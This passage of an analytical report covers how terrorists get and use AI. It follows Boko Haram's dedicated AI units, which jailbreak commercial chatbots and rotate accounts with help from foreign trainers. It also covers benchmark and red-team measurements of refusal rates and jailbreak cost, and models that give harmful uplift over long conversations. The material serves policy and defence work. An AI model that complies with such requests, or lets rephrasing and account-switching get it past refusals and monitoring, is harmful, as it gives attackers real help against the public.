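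Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Governments can track who is building the most powerful models by watching the largest computing clusters, because the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Stopping a novice from getting help with smallpox means controlling a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reproduce once somebody has reached it. Toner says that a capability that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

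Toner therefore calls chip export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement. She thinks they are a much more realistic way to limit how many organisations can build the clusters that train frontier models.

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model an AI system's performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the investment in dollars, *f*ₕ gives the amount of computing that investment buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance that training algorithms get from that computing. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, so the same investment buys more performance every year.

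The cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance can fall sharply. Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips doubled the computing available per dollar about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for this task every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

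As a result, more people can afford to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each person can reach a higher level for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Suppose that a large company, a smaller company and an individual all keep their budgets constant, and that a dangerous ability appears once a model is good enough. The large company reaches that point first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has moved further ahead, and in practice the leaders also increase their spending.

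If the cost of a $100 million training run fell at those rates, matching it would cost $50,000 after about six years. Nearly all of the forty European plots cost roughly that much or less. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from image recognition and training also requires skilled people. But an attacker would rarely need to wait that long. The basic model assumes that people use only AI models they have trained themselves, and Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer can remove the need for training by publishing a model's weights. For terrorists, the delay probably depends more on developers' release decisions than on the price of chips.

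Leading developers will not always see a danger first. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3, so a developer without a frontier budget could build a dangerous specialised biological model. A lead also matters less once extra performance stops being useful. If an older model already gives attackers all the help they can use, the defenders' better model protects people only if defence is feasible in that field.

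### What to do with the time

Toner calls the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models' abilities into common defensive software, and planning for recovery from large attacks. For biology, she suggests stricter screening of DNA orders, treatments that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better detection of outbreaks. She is not an expert in either field and offers these suggestions as a sketch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued more generally that society should work to reduce the harm from whatever capabilities spread.

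Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by slowing the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. Toner supports both but objects to denial as a permanent policy. She has found that many advocates of denial, when pressed, want something closer to a delay of a year or two. When she wrote, she thought one buffer had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

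In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between frontier models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Toner's estimate of a couple of years is longer partly because it covers the time until a comparable model can run on a gaming computer. A developer may publish a comparable model that needs a server within a few months of the frontier model, so a group that can pay for a server may have the capability well before a lone attacker at home.

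Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and they see no equivalent for AI. They think chip controls are a modest and reasonable way to protect a national lead, but much less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible. A government serious about denial would have to restrict open-weight models, then API access, and perhaps what researchers may publish. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still make all these controls ineffective.

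Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm. Their best example is software that searches other software for flaws. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, but they became a standard part of defence because defenders had better access to their own systems and funded much of the tools' development. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

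Like the case for open models, this example does not carry over well to biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Kapoor and Narayanan make the good counterpoint that governments can already tighten controls on the materials and equipment a biological attack requires.

It is less clear that governments will build resilience. Doing so requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has a poor record at this. An imperfect delay that a government imposes may protect people better than an unfunded resilience programme. If the buffer lasts only a few months, most of Toner's biological measures would not be ready in time, so extra months of delay would be very valuable. Toner concedes that her strategy might fail if AI advances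 very quickly, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Why sceptics expect little change

All of these writers assume that a capable model would make some terrorists much more dangerous. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect a smaller effect in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They argue that terrorist groups are usually conservative about weapons because failure harms them so much. A new kind of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing it first gives the authorities more chances to notice. Familiar methods work well enough. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and even the September 11 attacks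 combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism.

Byman and Subrahmanian also think information is seldom the main obstacle. Many attacks fail because the attackers are inexperienced, careless or under stress. Advanced operations need money, secrecy and people who trust one another, and a chatbot does not replace any of these. The brief predicts that AI will make low-level attackers modestly more competent and help with propaganda, recruitment and fraud. It adds that even small improvements matter where lone attackers are already a serious threat.

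The Islamic State's experience with vehicle bombs also suggests that terrorist groups depend on skilled people. According to Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, the group made increasingly lethal vehicle bombs in Iraq and Syria through trial and error. The bombs got worse towards the end of the Battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the skilled engineers had been killed. Any written instructions the engineers left behind evidently didn't make up for their loss.

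An article in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center, argued earlier in 2026 that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that many anticipated threats remain hypothetical. Cyberterrorism raised similar fears. President Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes", but no one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Heavy spending on imagined attacks also leaves governments with less money to address likely ones.

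However, past behaviour may be a poor guide. Groups avoided difficult weapons partly because they had few experts, and AI may be able to do some of an expert's work. Clumsy early use is not very reassuring either. Broekaert and Clarke describe a common pattern in which groups experiment badly, refine their methods as the commercial product improves, and then advance sharply before the authorities respond. They conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe and the more likely ones only moderately more severe, though small gains can compound.

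AI could also change terrorism without causing a catastrophe. A contributor to War on the Rocks expects non-state actors to use it in relatively simple attacks with increasingly autonomous weapons. On this view, the danger comes from the weapons' ability to pick out their targets, which a debate about pathogens would not cover.

### A laboratory trial

If practical skill is the main obstacle, a model that answers questions well should help much less in a laboratory than at a desk. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They gave 77 participants internet access and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 internet access alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would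 normally block some requests about biology.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

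Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A gap of one person is not evidence of a difference. On the task of growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered the success rate somewhat, or they may have more than doubled it.

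The participants' experience fits the sceptics' account. Models often gave wrong answers when the work required particular DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

But Hong and colleagues did not show that AI makes no difference. They had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

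Unlike a terrorist, participants had a working laboratory provided, did not need to obtain materials or hide their work, and never had to join the separate tasks into one project. But they also faced limits that a terrorist might not. They could not ask other people for help or study between sessions, and they had only four hours of training in using AI. The models they used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also measured an average, while governments worry most about the rare person who is unusually able and persistent.

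Models gave novices a much larger advantage in the desk-based test described earlier. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the advantage may disappear in laboratory work.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is a partial counterexample to the claim that organisation and nerve matter more than information. The sect had plenty of both and, according to CSIS, many scientists and engineers, yet it achieved only limited weaponisation. This fits the earlier point that instructions do not make up for a lack of practical skill.

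A modern model might still have been useful to Aum. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can judge a model's suggestions and ask precise questions, while novices may not recognise a wrong answer. If so, a model that helps find out why a procedure failed could be more useful to a group with trained staff and its own premises than to a beginner. The sceptics' view may therefore hold for most terrorists but not for the few groups that are already well organised.

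Aum also did not share most groups' preference for familiar weapons. CSIS explains that most groups have supporters they do not want to harm and political aims that indiscriminate killing could damage. Cults and nihilists who want society to collapse lack these reasons for restraint. They are rare, and many of the nihilists act alone, without Aum's resources. But the typical group's habits offer little reassurance about an attack that could kill thousands of people.

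### Hadley's reply

Hadley thinks a model with its safeguards removed, run on private hardware, meets the sceptics' own criteria for a technology terrorists adopt, and he calls it reliable, mature, useful for many purposes and hard to detect. "Reliable" is generous, since he also says that removing safeguards can measurably degrade a model's performance. Otherwise, this is a good answer to anyone who thinks terrorists will ignore AI because it is too exotic. But ordinary software such as a spreadsheet also meets most of the criteria, so meeting them does not show that AI would make attacks more harmful.

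Hadley's evidence on that point comes from the pilot of his benchmark, which compared models' answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. This weakens the objection that a search engine would do just as well. But a model needed only one such answer to be counted, and Hadley's team graded the text without testing whether anyone could act on it.

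Hadley also thinks people who make the search-engine objection are looking for a single decisive piece of information. Over a long conversation, a model might correct a would-be attacker's mistake, settle his doubts or respond as if his project were serious. AI could then give him some of the nerve that sceptics think it cannot supply. CSIS partly agrees. It expects extremist chatbots to act as mentors to isolated people, but notes that most isolated people never become terrorists. No one could ethically run a trial of whether a chatbot makes someone more willing to kill, so the evidence has to come from what investigators find after plots and attacks.

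## What armed groups and lone attackers have been found using

Most terrorists whose use of AI has become public used ordinary commercial chatbots, and some got around the chatbots' refusals. The fullest evidence about an organised group comes from northeast Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed former members of Boko Haram. Before her study appeared in July 2026, researchers relied mostly on material from internet forums and Telegram channels, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. Those are good places to find propaganda, but groups have little reason to plan attacks there.

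### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. It has two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). For her study *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

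Press accounts differ on when the interviews took place. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, which draws on a review of the full 93-page report, puts them in 2025 and 2026, as does Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), for which Juelich gave an interview. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, and Modern Ghana puts the last ones in mid-2025. Those two probably confuse the dates of the interviews with the dates of the events described in them. According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a report by the news agency AFP, the former members could speak about AI use from 2023 through 2024, and one of them about 2025. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*,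 gives mid-2025 as the latest date. The study therefore describes the factions' use of models that are now more than a year old.

The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Meta and DeepSeek have also published model weights, but the former members talked about accounts and paid subscriptions, so Boko Haram was using commercial accounts, with jailbreaks when a service refused a request.

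Both factions set up dedicated AI units, which ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at five to 20 people each. The units asked the models questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other members. They also managed the accounts and subscriptions, with help from Islamic State-linked contacts outside Nigeria. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or the unit and waited for an answer. Small Wars Journal adds that leaders restricted access to keep oversight. An AI company's records would have shown only a handful of users, though they were asking on behalf of a whole armed group.

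The units consulted AI before, during and after operations, asking about captured weapons, explosive devices, attack plans, logistics, security and what had gone wrong in previous operations. Many of the questions would have looked harmless on their own. When the Nigerian army dug trenches around its bases, ISWAP members asked how to jump them on motorcycles, which they had seen done in a film. The faction eventually jumped the trenches in an attack, but eighteen fighters died in training and only eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

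AI services sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning. The former members told Juelich that this was manageable. The factions had trained selected users in jailbreaking, and those users could ask the foreign trainers for help when a service still would not answer. They changed accounts when a company blocked one or when using it became risky, and when one company's model refused, they tried another company's. Juelich did not test whether any of this would work against the newest safeguards. AI companies told the New York Times that their safety measures had improved significantly since 2024, the year most of the study covers.

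### How much the interviews can show

Nobody outside the group has confirmed most of this. Premium Times found that many of the report's central claims rely on defectors' accounts, and that Juelich offers no forensic evidence, company records or technical data linking the group to the services. She also doesn't say in the report whether she asked the companies to check. She acknowledges that she could not corroborate several claims because the group is secretive and its active members are hard to reach.

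Defectors have reasons to exaggerate or play things down, and some were recalling events from two or three years earlier. One told Juelich that the group had received an answer on everything, which is hard to reconcile with what others said about refusals. Still, members of two rival factions, trained by different people, described much the same arrangement of units, accounts and restricted access, which one man's boasting would not explain.

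The interviews are much weaker evidence about uplift. Former members said their bombs became more powerful and smaller units carried out better-coordinated attacks with fewer losses. They may be right, but a group in its second decade of fighting also improves through experience, captured equipment and foreign advice. The foreigners who taught them to use AI may also have taught them other things. Juelich says she cannot determine whether AI measurably improved what the group could do. ASIS International overstates the evidence by treating the gains as a sign of uplift.

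A former commander is a good witness to which app he used and who paid for it, and this is the testimony that matters for working out how groups obtain AI. He is much less able to judge whether an attack would have failed without the app.

Juelich's findings contradict the sceptics less than the headlines suggested. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that the interviews supported his own work, which suggests AI is more likely to be a "force multiplier" for existing methods than to produce new weapons. Some of the former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI remained conventional. Juelich thinks governments and companies have focused too much on catastrophes and too little on the ordinary military problems that AI helps with.

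### Training from abroad

Former ISWAP members said foreign Islamic State operatives visited repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to train the group in using AI. At one session, 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory watched a demonstration on a big screen. The visitors brought laptops with encryption and software to disguise the user's location, set up accounts, supplied paid subscriptions, and taught the commanders to prompt and jailbreak a model. Some of the training was online, and the trainers kept helping afterwards. A mid-ranking commander told Juelich that the men came from Libya, France and Arab countries. Modern Ghana also mentions instructors from Iraq and Afghanistan. JAS got its training from other jihadist contacts.

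Juelich concludes that knowledge of AI is spreading through the same channels armed groups have long used to share weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics. This makes the obstacles on the commercial route lower than they appear, because a network needs only a few people who can jailbreak a model. Customer checks may not help much either, since a supporter in another country with clean documents and a working bank card could open or pay for the account. If that account is banned, the same people can supply another.

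How far the practice has spread is less certain. Juelich writes that similar training "has likely reached other affiliates" of the Islamic State, because the organisation shares technical skills across its provinces. This is a sensible inference, but she did not observe such training. She wants researchers to find out whether other Islamic State affiliates, groups linked to al-Qaeda and non-jihadist armed groups have adopted the practice.

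The former members described subscriptions, but a network that can deliver a laptop with a subscription already set up could also deliver one with an open-weight model installed. The fighters who received it would not need to know how to install anything.

### Lone attackers and small plots

In the best-known British case, which predates ChatGPT, Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed the attempt with a chatbot on a commercial companion app, and did not need a frontier model to do so.

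In his annual report for 2023, Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, considered seven kinds of harm that terrorists might cause with generative AI. He was wary of legislating too early. According to LADbible's *Security expert issues chilling warning over how AI could be used*, he knew of only one case, Chail's, in which a chatbot had engaged in a conversation to plan an attack. Hall said that the lack of AI-enabled attacks might mean "the whole issue is overblown".

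American investigators had described other uses before Hall's report came out in July 2025. Las Vegas police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel that January had used ChatGPT, a commercial service, while preparing. After a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May, federal investigators said that he had consulted an AI chat program about explosives. They did not disclose which one, but it was probably also a commercial service. Neither case necessarily contradicts Hall, since using a chatbot like a search engine is different from discussing a plan with it, as Chail did.

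According to Small Wars Journal, Broekaert and Webber found that plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. The plotters used the tools to learn faster, visualise scenarios and get interactive, step-by-step guidance. Tech Against Terrorism, Hadley's organisation, had more than 30 cases in its incident tracker by July 2026. That month it also published findings about extremist groups and chatbots. *AI Chatbots Emerge As New Terror Planning Tools* (Prior, 2026) presents these as evidence that al-Qaeda and others now use chatbots for planning. Supporters in extremist channels have also shared paid subscriptions, so that several people can use one person's account.

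Some of this growth probably comes from better detection. Detectives who in 2022 would not have thought to look for chatbot conversations now do so routinely, and companies have more staff looking for misuse. Chatbots have also become so common that many attackers would have used one for something, as they would a map or a search engine. The number of cases involving AI does not show how often AI made an attack more likely or more harmful.

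### What the public record misses

The public record is biased towards commercial services because the companies that run them keep copies of conversations and records of subscription payments. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves traces only on their own equipment, which investigators will find only if they seize it and know what to look for. Even if half of all terrorist users had moved to local models, most publicly known cases might still involve ChatGPT accounts.

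Reports about criminals have the same problem. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic could describe the scheme because it ran on the company's own service. A developer's threat report can show that criminals use its product, but not how many of them prefer a private model.

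Logs also help only if someone recognises what is in them. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described terrorist groups' use of AI in Africa as emerging and having "little sophistication". Its evidence on ISWAP was that the faction used AI to edit videos and written messages. If Juelich's interviewees are right, foreign trainers had by then been visiting ISWAP for about two years, and the faction had its own AI unit. If so, outside researchers had missed a great deal of *commercial* use by a group that many people were studying. The companies may have noticed some of it without saying so. The public record therefore undercounts both routes, each by an unknown amount.

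Juelich's evidence comes from interviews, so it does not depend on a company's logs. A former commander could have told her about a model stored on a laptop as easily as about a subscription, but the services her interviewees named were commercial. This is better evidence that Boko Haram used commercial services than any number of banned accounts would be. However, the interviews cover only one movement, only until about the middle of 2025, and only people who had left it.

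The evidence is also biased towards attackers who were caught. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, considers how future AI might make plotters harder to detect, either by giving them better advice on avoiding capture or by reducing their need to contact other people for help. If so, the attackers who used AI most skilfully would be missing from court records. By contrast, adopting AI brought Boko Haram more contact with outsiders, more payments and more equipment to move. The concern applies better to a lone attacker, who without AI might have had to ask someone a question that gave him away.

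Another explanation for why commercial services dominate the known cases is that they worked well enough. Boko Haram's trained users did not find the models' refusals much of a hindrance. CSIS expects terrorists to keep relying on commercial models, open-source tools and other widely available platforms rather than develop their own frontier systems. But the balance between hosted and downloaded models could change quickly if companies got much better at keeping these users out, because a local model might then be worth the inconvenience. The present pattern is partly a result of weak safeguards, so it is a poor guide to what terrorists would do if safeguards were strong.

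### What a shift to local models would look like

Seized devices would provide the clearest evidence of how suspects got access to AI. If investigators began to find model weights on suspects' computers, together with the software to run them and signs of recent use, there would be little doubt that the suspects were running the models themselves. For such evidence to accumulate across cases, police and prosecutors would have to record whether the program ran on a company's servers or on the suspect's own machine. A court filing that mentions only "an AI program" is almost useless for this purpose.

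New interviews with defectors would be nearly as good, particularly with those who left after mid-2025. Interviewers could ask whether their group's AI worked offline, who had installed it and whether the group still paid for subscriptions. Because the Islamic State trained ISWAP's commanders, a change in what its trainers teach might show up before a change in what fighters do.

Chatter in extremist channels is weaker evidence. People who discuss private models there may be interested in them but unable to run one, or may just enjoy giving advice. A fall in the number of accounts that companies ban would be even more ambiguous. It might mean that terrorists had moved to local models or become better at hiding, or that companies were looking less hard.

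Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies see suspicious behaviour, intelligence agencies hold classified reports, and researchers such as Juelich collect testimony, but nobody has a secure way to combine this information. She proposes a centre where company representatives and government officials with security clearances could share what they know. The centre would resemble Heath's pipeline for reports of terrorist misuse, but would handle classified material and could run secret tests of models.

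Such a centre could also notice when none of the main providers can find an account connected to a suspect, which no single company could do alone. If police had recovered a plan that the suspect plainly wrote with a model's help, investigators would have to rule out that he borrowed someone else's subscription or went through a reseller. If they could, and such cases kept occurring, that would be good evidence that attackers had stopped needing an account.

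## How well commercial AI services keep such users out

As long as terrorists depend on commercial accounts, AI companies can turn them away as customers, refuse their requests, close their accounts or call the police. Most of these measures work better against one inexperienced person than against an organisation with helpers abroad.

### Opening an account

AI companies do not serve every country. They can estimate a customer's location from their internet address, phone number and payment card, and turn away anyone who appears to be in an unsupported country. This may stop someone who has no foreign card and doesn't know how to hide their location. It only delays a group with contacts abroad, such as Boko Haram, whose foreign trainers supplied subscriptions and software to disguise its location. It does not stop a lone attacker in Britain or the United States, where the main services are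 available.

A payment card links an account to a bank customer and gives investigators a name to start with, but free chatbots don't require one. A full identity check requires an official document and perhaps a live photograph. It would stop someone on a sanctions list, if the company checks the list, and deter some people who don't want to leave their name. But a lone attacker unknown to the police could pass with his own passport, and a group would need only one person who can pass, such as a cell member with a clean record or an armed group's supporter abroad.

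AI may also make these checks easier to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured whether models could copy themselves across the internet. The tasks included passing financial services' customer checks, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The models did best at the early stages, which involve obtaining money and computing power, though AISI had simplified the tasks.

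### Refusals and filters

Once a customer has an account, the first obstacle is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. This stops people who ask openly for what they want and give up after a refusal, but it may only delay anyone who rephrases the question or tries another company's model.

Filters are separate programs that scan the user's request or the model's answer and block what looks dangerous. A user who talks the model out of refusing still has to get past them, so they stop many casual attempts that refusal alone would miss. They only delay someone with the skill to defeat both the refusals and the filters. AISI found that companies had defended biology much better than most other fields, partly because some filters were built for biology alone.

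Developers give terrorism less consistent attention. In August 2026, GNET compared system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions it as a scenario for testers, but neither company defines the term. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language.

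### The benchmark pilot

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes the pilot of the organisation's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, the most direct published measurement of how models respond to terrorist requests. The team graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. The questions were in English and covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the team's list (the press release counts 151). Testers asked each question once, with no follow-up.

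The models refused outright 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of answers, they refused at first but then supplied the content. About a third of all answers gave usable uplift.

The models complied with 17 percent of requests when testers said they wanted to cause harm, and with 42 percent when testers said the same technical content was for research. Few attackers will announce their intentions, so the higher figure is probably more realistic.

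Protection also varied by subject. Models refused about 80 percent of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, autonomous operations and planning by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Developers seem to have prepared for the questions they expected, but an armed group could ask many others.

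These results are weaker evidence about commercial services than the headlines implied. Only four of the 27 models were closed. The other 23 were open-weight, including two stripped models that complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model answered the same number of questions, removing those two would raise the average refusal rate from 57 to about 61 percent. That is still poor, but it averages models from many developers, and a terrorist could run most of them without any company's permission. Anthropic's Claude ranked among the safest models, alongside the open-weight Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones, although four closed models are too few to show much about closed models in general.

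The uplift grades also deserve some caution, because they depend on the quality of the equivalent web searches with which each answer was compared. A search that missed easy material would make the models look more helpful than they were. Even so, this comparison is much better than asking whether the information exists somewhere online. About three-quarters of the answers that were not outright refusals counted as uplift, a surprisingly high share. For nine models, the team judged at least some of the weapons content accurate enough to act on.

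Hadley's organisation says its figures are a minimum, because a real user would ask again after a refusal. That is right about the models but less clearly right about a service, where a customer who sent dozens of questions about attacks might lose his account before finishing. The pilot did not test whether this would happen.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested, but the effort required had grown a great deal. For one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness and get answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, getting such answers took an expert more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI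 expects a novice would need far longer.

In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that jailbreaks typically took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies, 2025). A group that wants help with a vehicle bomb or an ambush may therefore face much weaker defences than one that wants a pathogen.

AISI found that more capable models were not much better at resisting attack. Scores on a standard test of ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Resistance depended on how much effort the developer had put into building and testing its defences.

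FAR.AI, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated how much an attacker using its testing software would spend to find a universal jailbreak for different companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry. The estimated cost was $58 for the weakest of four leading closed models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts on each model, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

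This is consistent with AISI's perfect record, because FAR.AI combined techniques that were already public, while AISI's experts could invent new ones. It also does not show that the two strongest models are secure. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) reports that a researcher got Fable 5 to answer questions about explosives within two days of its launch in June. Uri Klempner works for Alice, a company that sells safety services to AI developers. Hours of expert labour may also become a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. AISI announced in February 2026 that it had developed an automated attack that could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

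Still, Klempner says that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort needed to advance a plot doubles. By that rule, a fortyfold increase would leave one in forty. But the rule applies to the whole plot, and seven hours is a small part of a plot that takes weeks. The need for an expert is a bigger obstacle, and it should stop most lone attackers unless someone shares a working method with them. A group, though, can train one member and send him everyone's questions, as Boko Haram did.

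FAR.AI also points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try another. For attackers who do, the $58 matters more than the $14,000, at least for tasks the weaker model can do well enough.

### Monitoring, bans and the police

Some questions look dangerous only in light of what the user asked earlier. Gizmodo describes a test in which researchers asked consumer chatbots for help with planning violence. Claude performed best, refusing to give actionable help in 49 of 72 cases. In one case it declined to answer an ordinary question about where to buy a knife because the user had already asked about revenge, school stabbings and the layout of a particular school.

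Companies have also begun to look for warning signs across separate conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and says the company trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high risk. This is a sensible middle course between ignoring suspicious users and banning them. It should work best against a lone attacker who asks everything from one account. A group that spreads its questions over several accounts, or asks mostly about logistics, gives the company much less evidence.

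Monitoring within a conversation can also fail badly. In February 2026 Klempner's company had testers pose as lone attackers and hold long conversations with several flagship models, without technical jailbreaks. Specialists with doctorates in chemistry and biology then judged the answers. One conversation ran to 54 pages, and the model helped at every stage, from obtaining dangerous biological material onwards. Klempner reasonably concludes that developers should judge where a conversation is heading as well as each request in it. His company chose which conversations to describe, though, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

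A ban removes the user's account and any useful history in it. It stops someone who has no second identity or payment card, or who is scared off. It is mainly a nuisance to an organised group such as Boko Haram, whose users switched accounts. Bans would work better if companies could recognise a banned user under a new name, but that would require them to keep, and perhaps share, more information about their customers.

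Referral to the police is the only layer of control that can stop an attack as well as end the attacker's use of a chatbot. It works best against a lone attacker in a country with a functioning police force. Police cannot easily reach the commander of an armed group in territory the group controls, although they may be able to find a supporter abroad who pays for his subscription.

AI services have difficulty knowing which users to report to the police. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's 100 million users are planning violence, and that its monitoring detects 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging one innocent user in a thousand. It would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, and staff would have to review them all. If staff reported everyone flagged, the police would learn to ignore the reports, but if they were too reluctant to report, they might miss somebody dangerous.

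### Other people's accounts

Sign-up checks work only if the person who opens an account is the one who uses it. Criminals steal and sell logins to online services, including AI services. People also lend accounts to friends, and extremists have shared paid subscriptions in their channels.

A stolen account suits a few urgent questions better than months of planning, because its owner may notice strange conversations or charges and the company may notice a login from a new country or device. An account that a willing supporter opens for somebody else can last longer, because it doesn't produce these warning signs and the supporter can pass new identity checks and answer the company's emails. Companies can limit the number of devices on an account or ask for new proof of identity when its use changes sharply, but both measures would catch many shared accounts, most of which belong to families,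 colleagues and people saving money.

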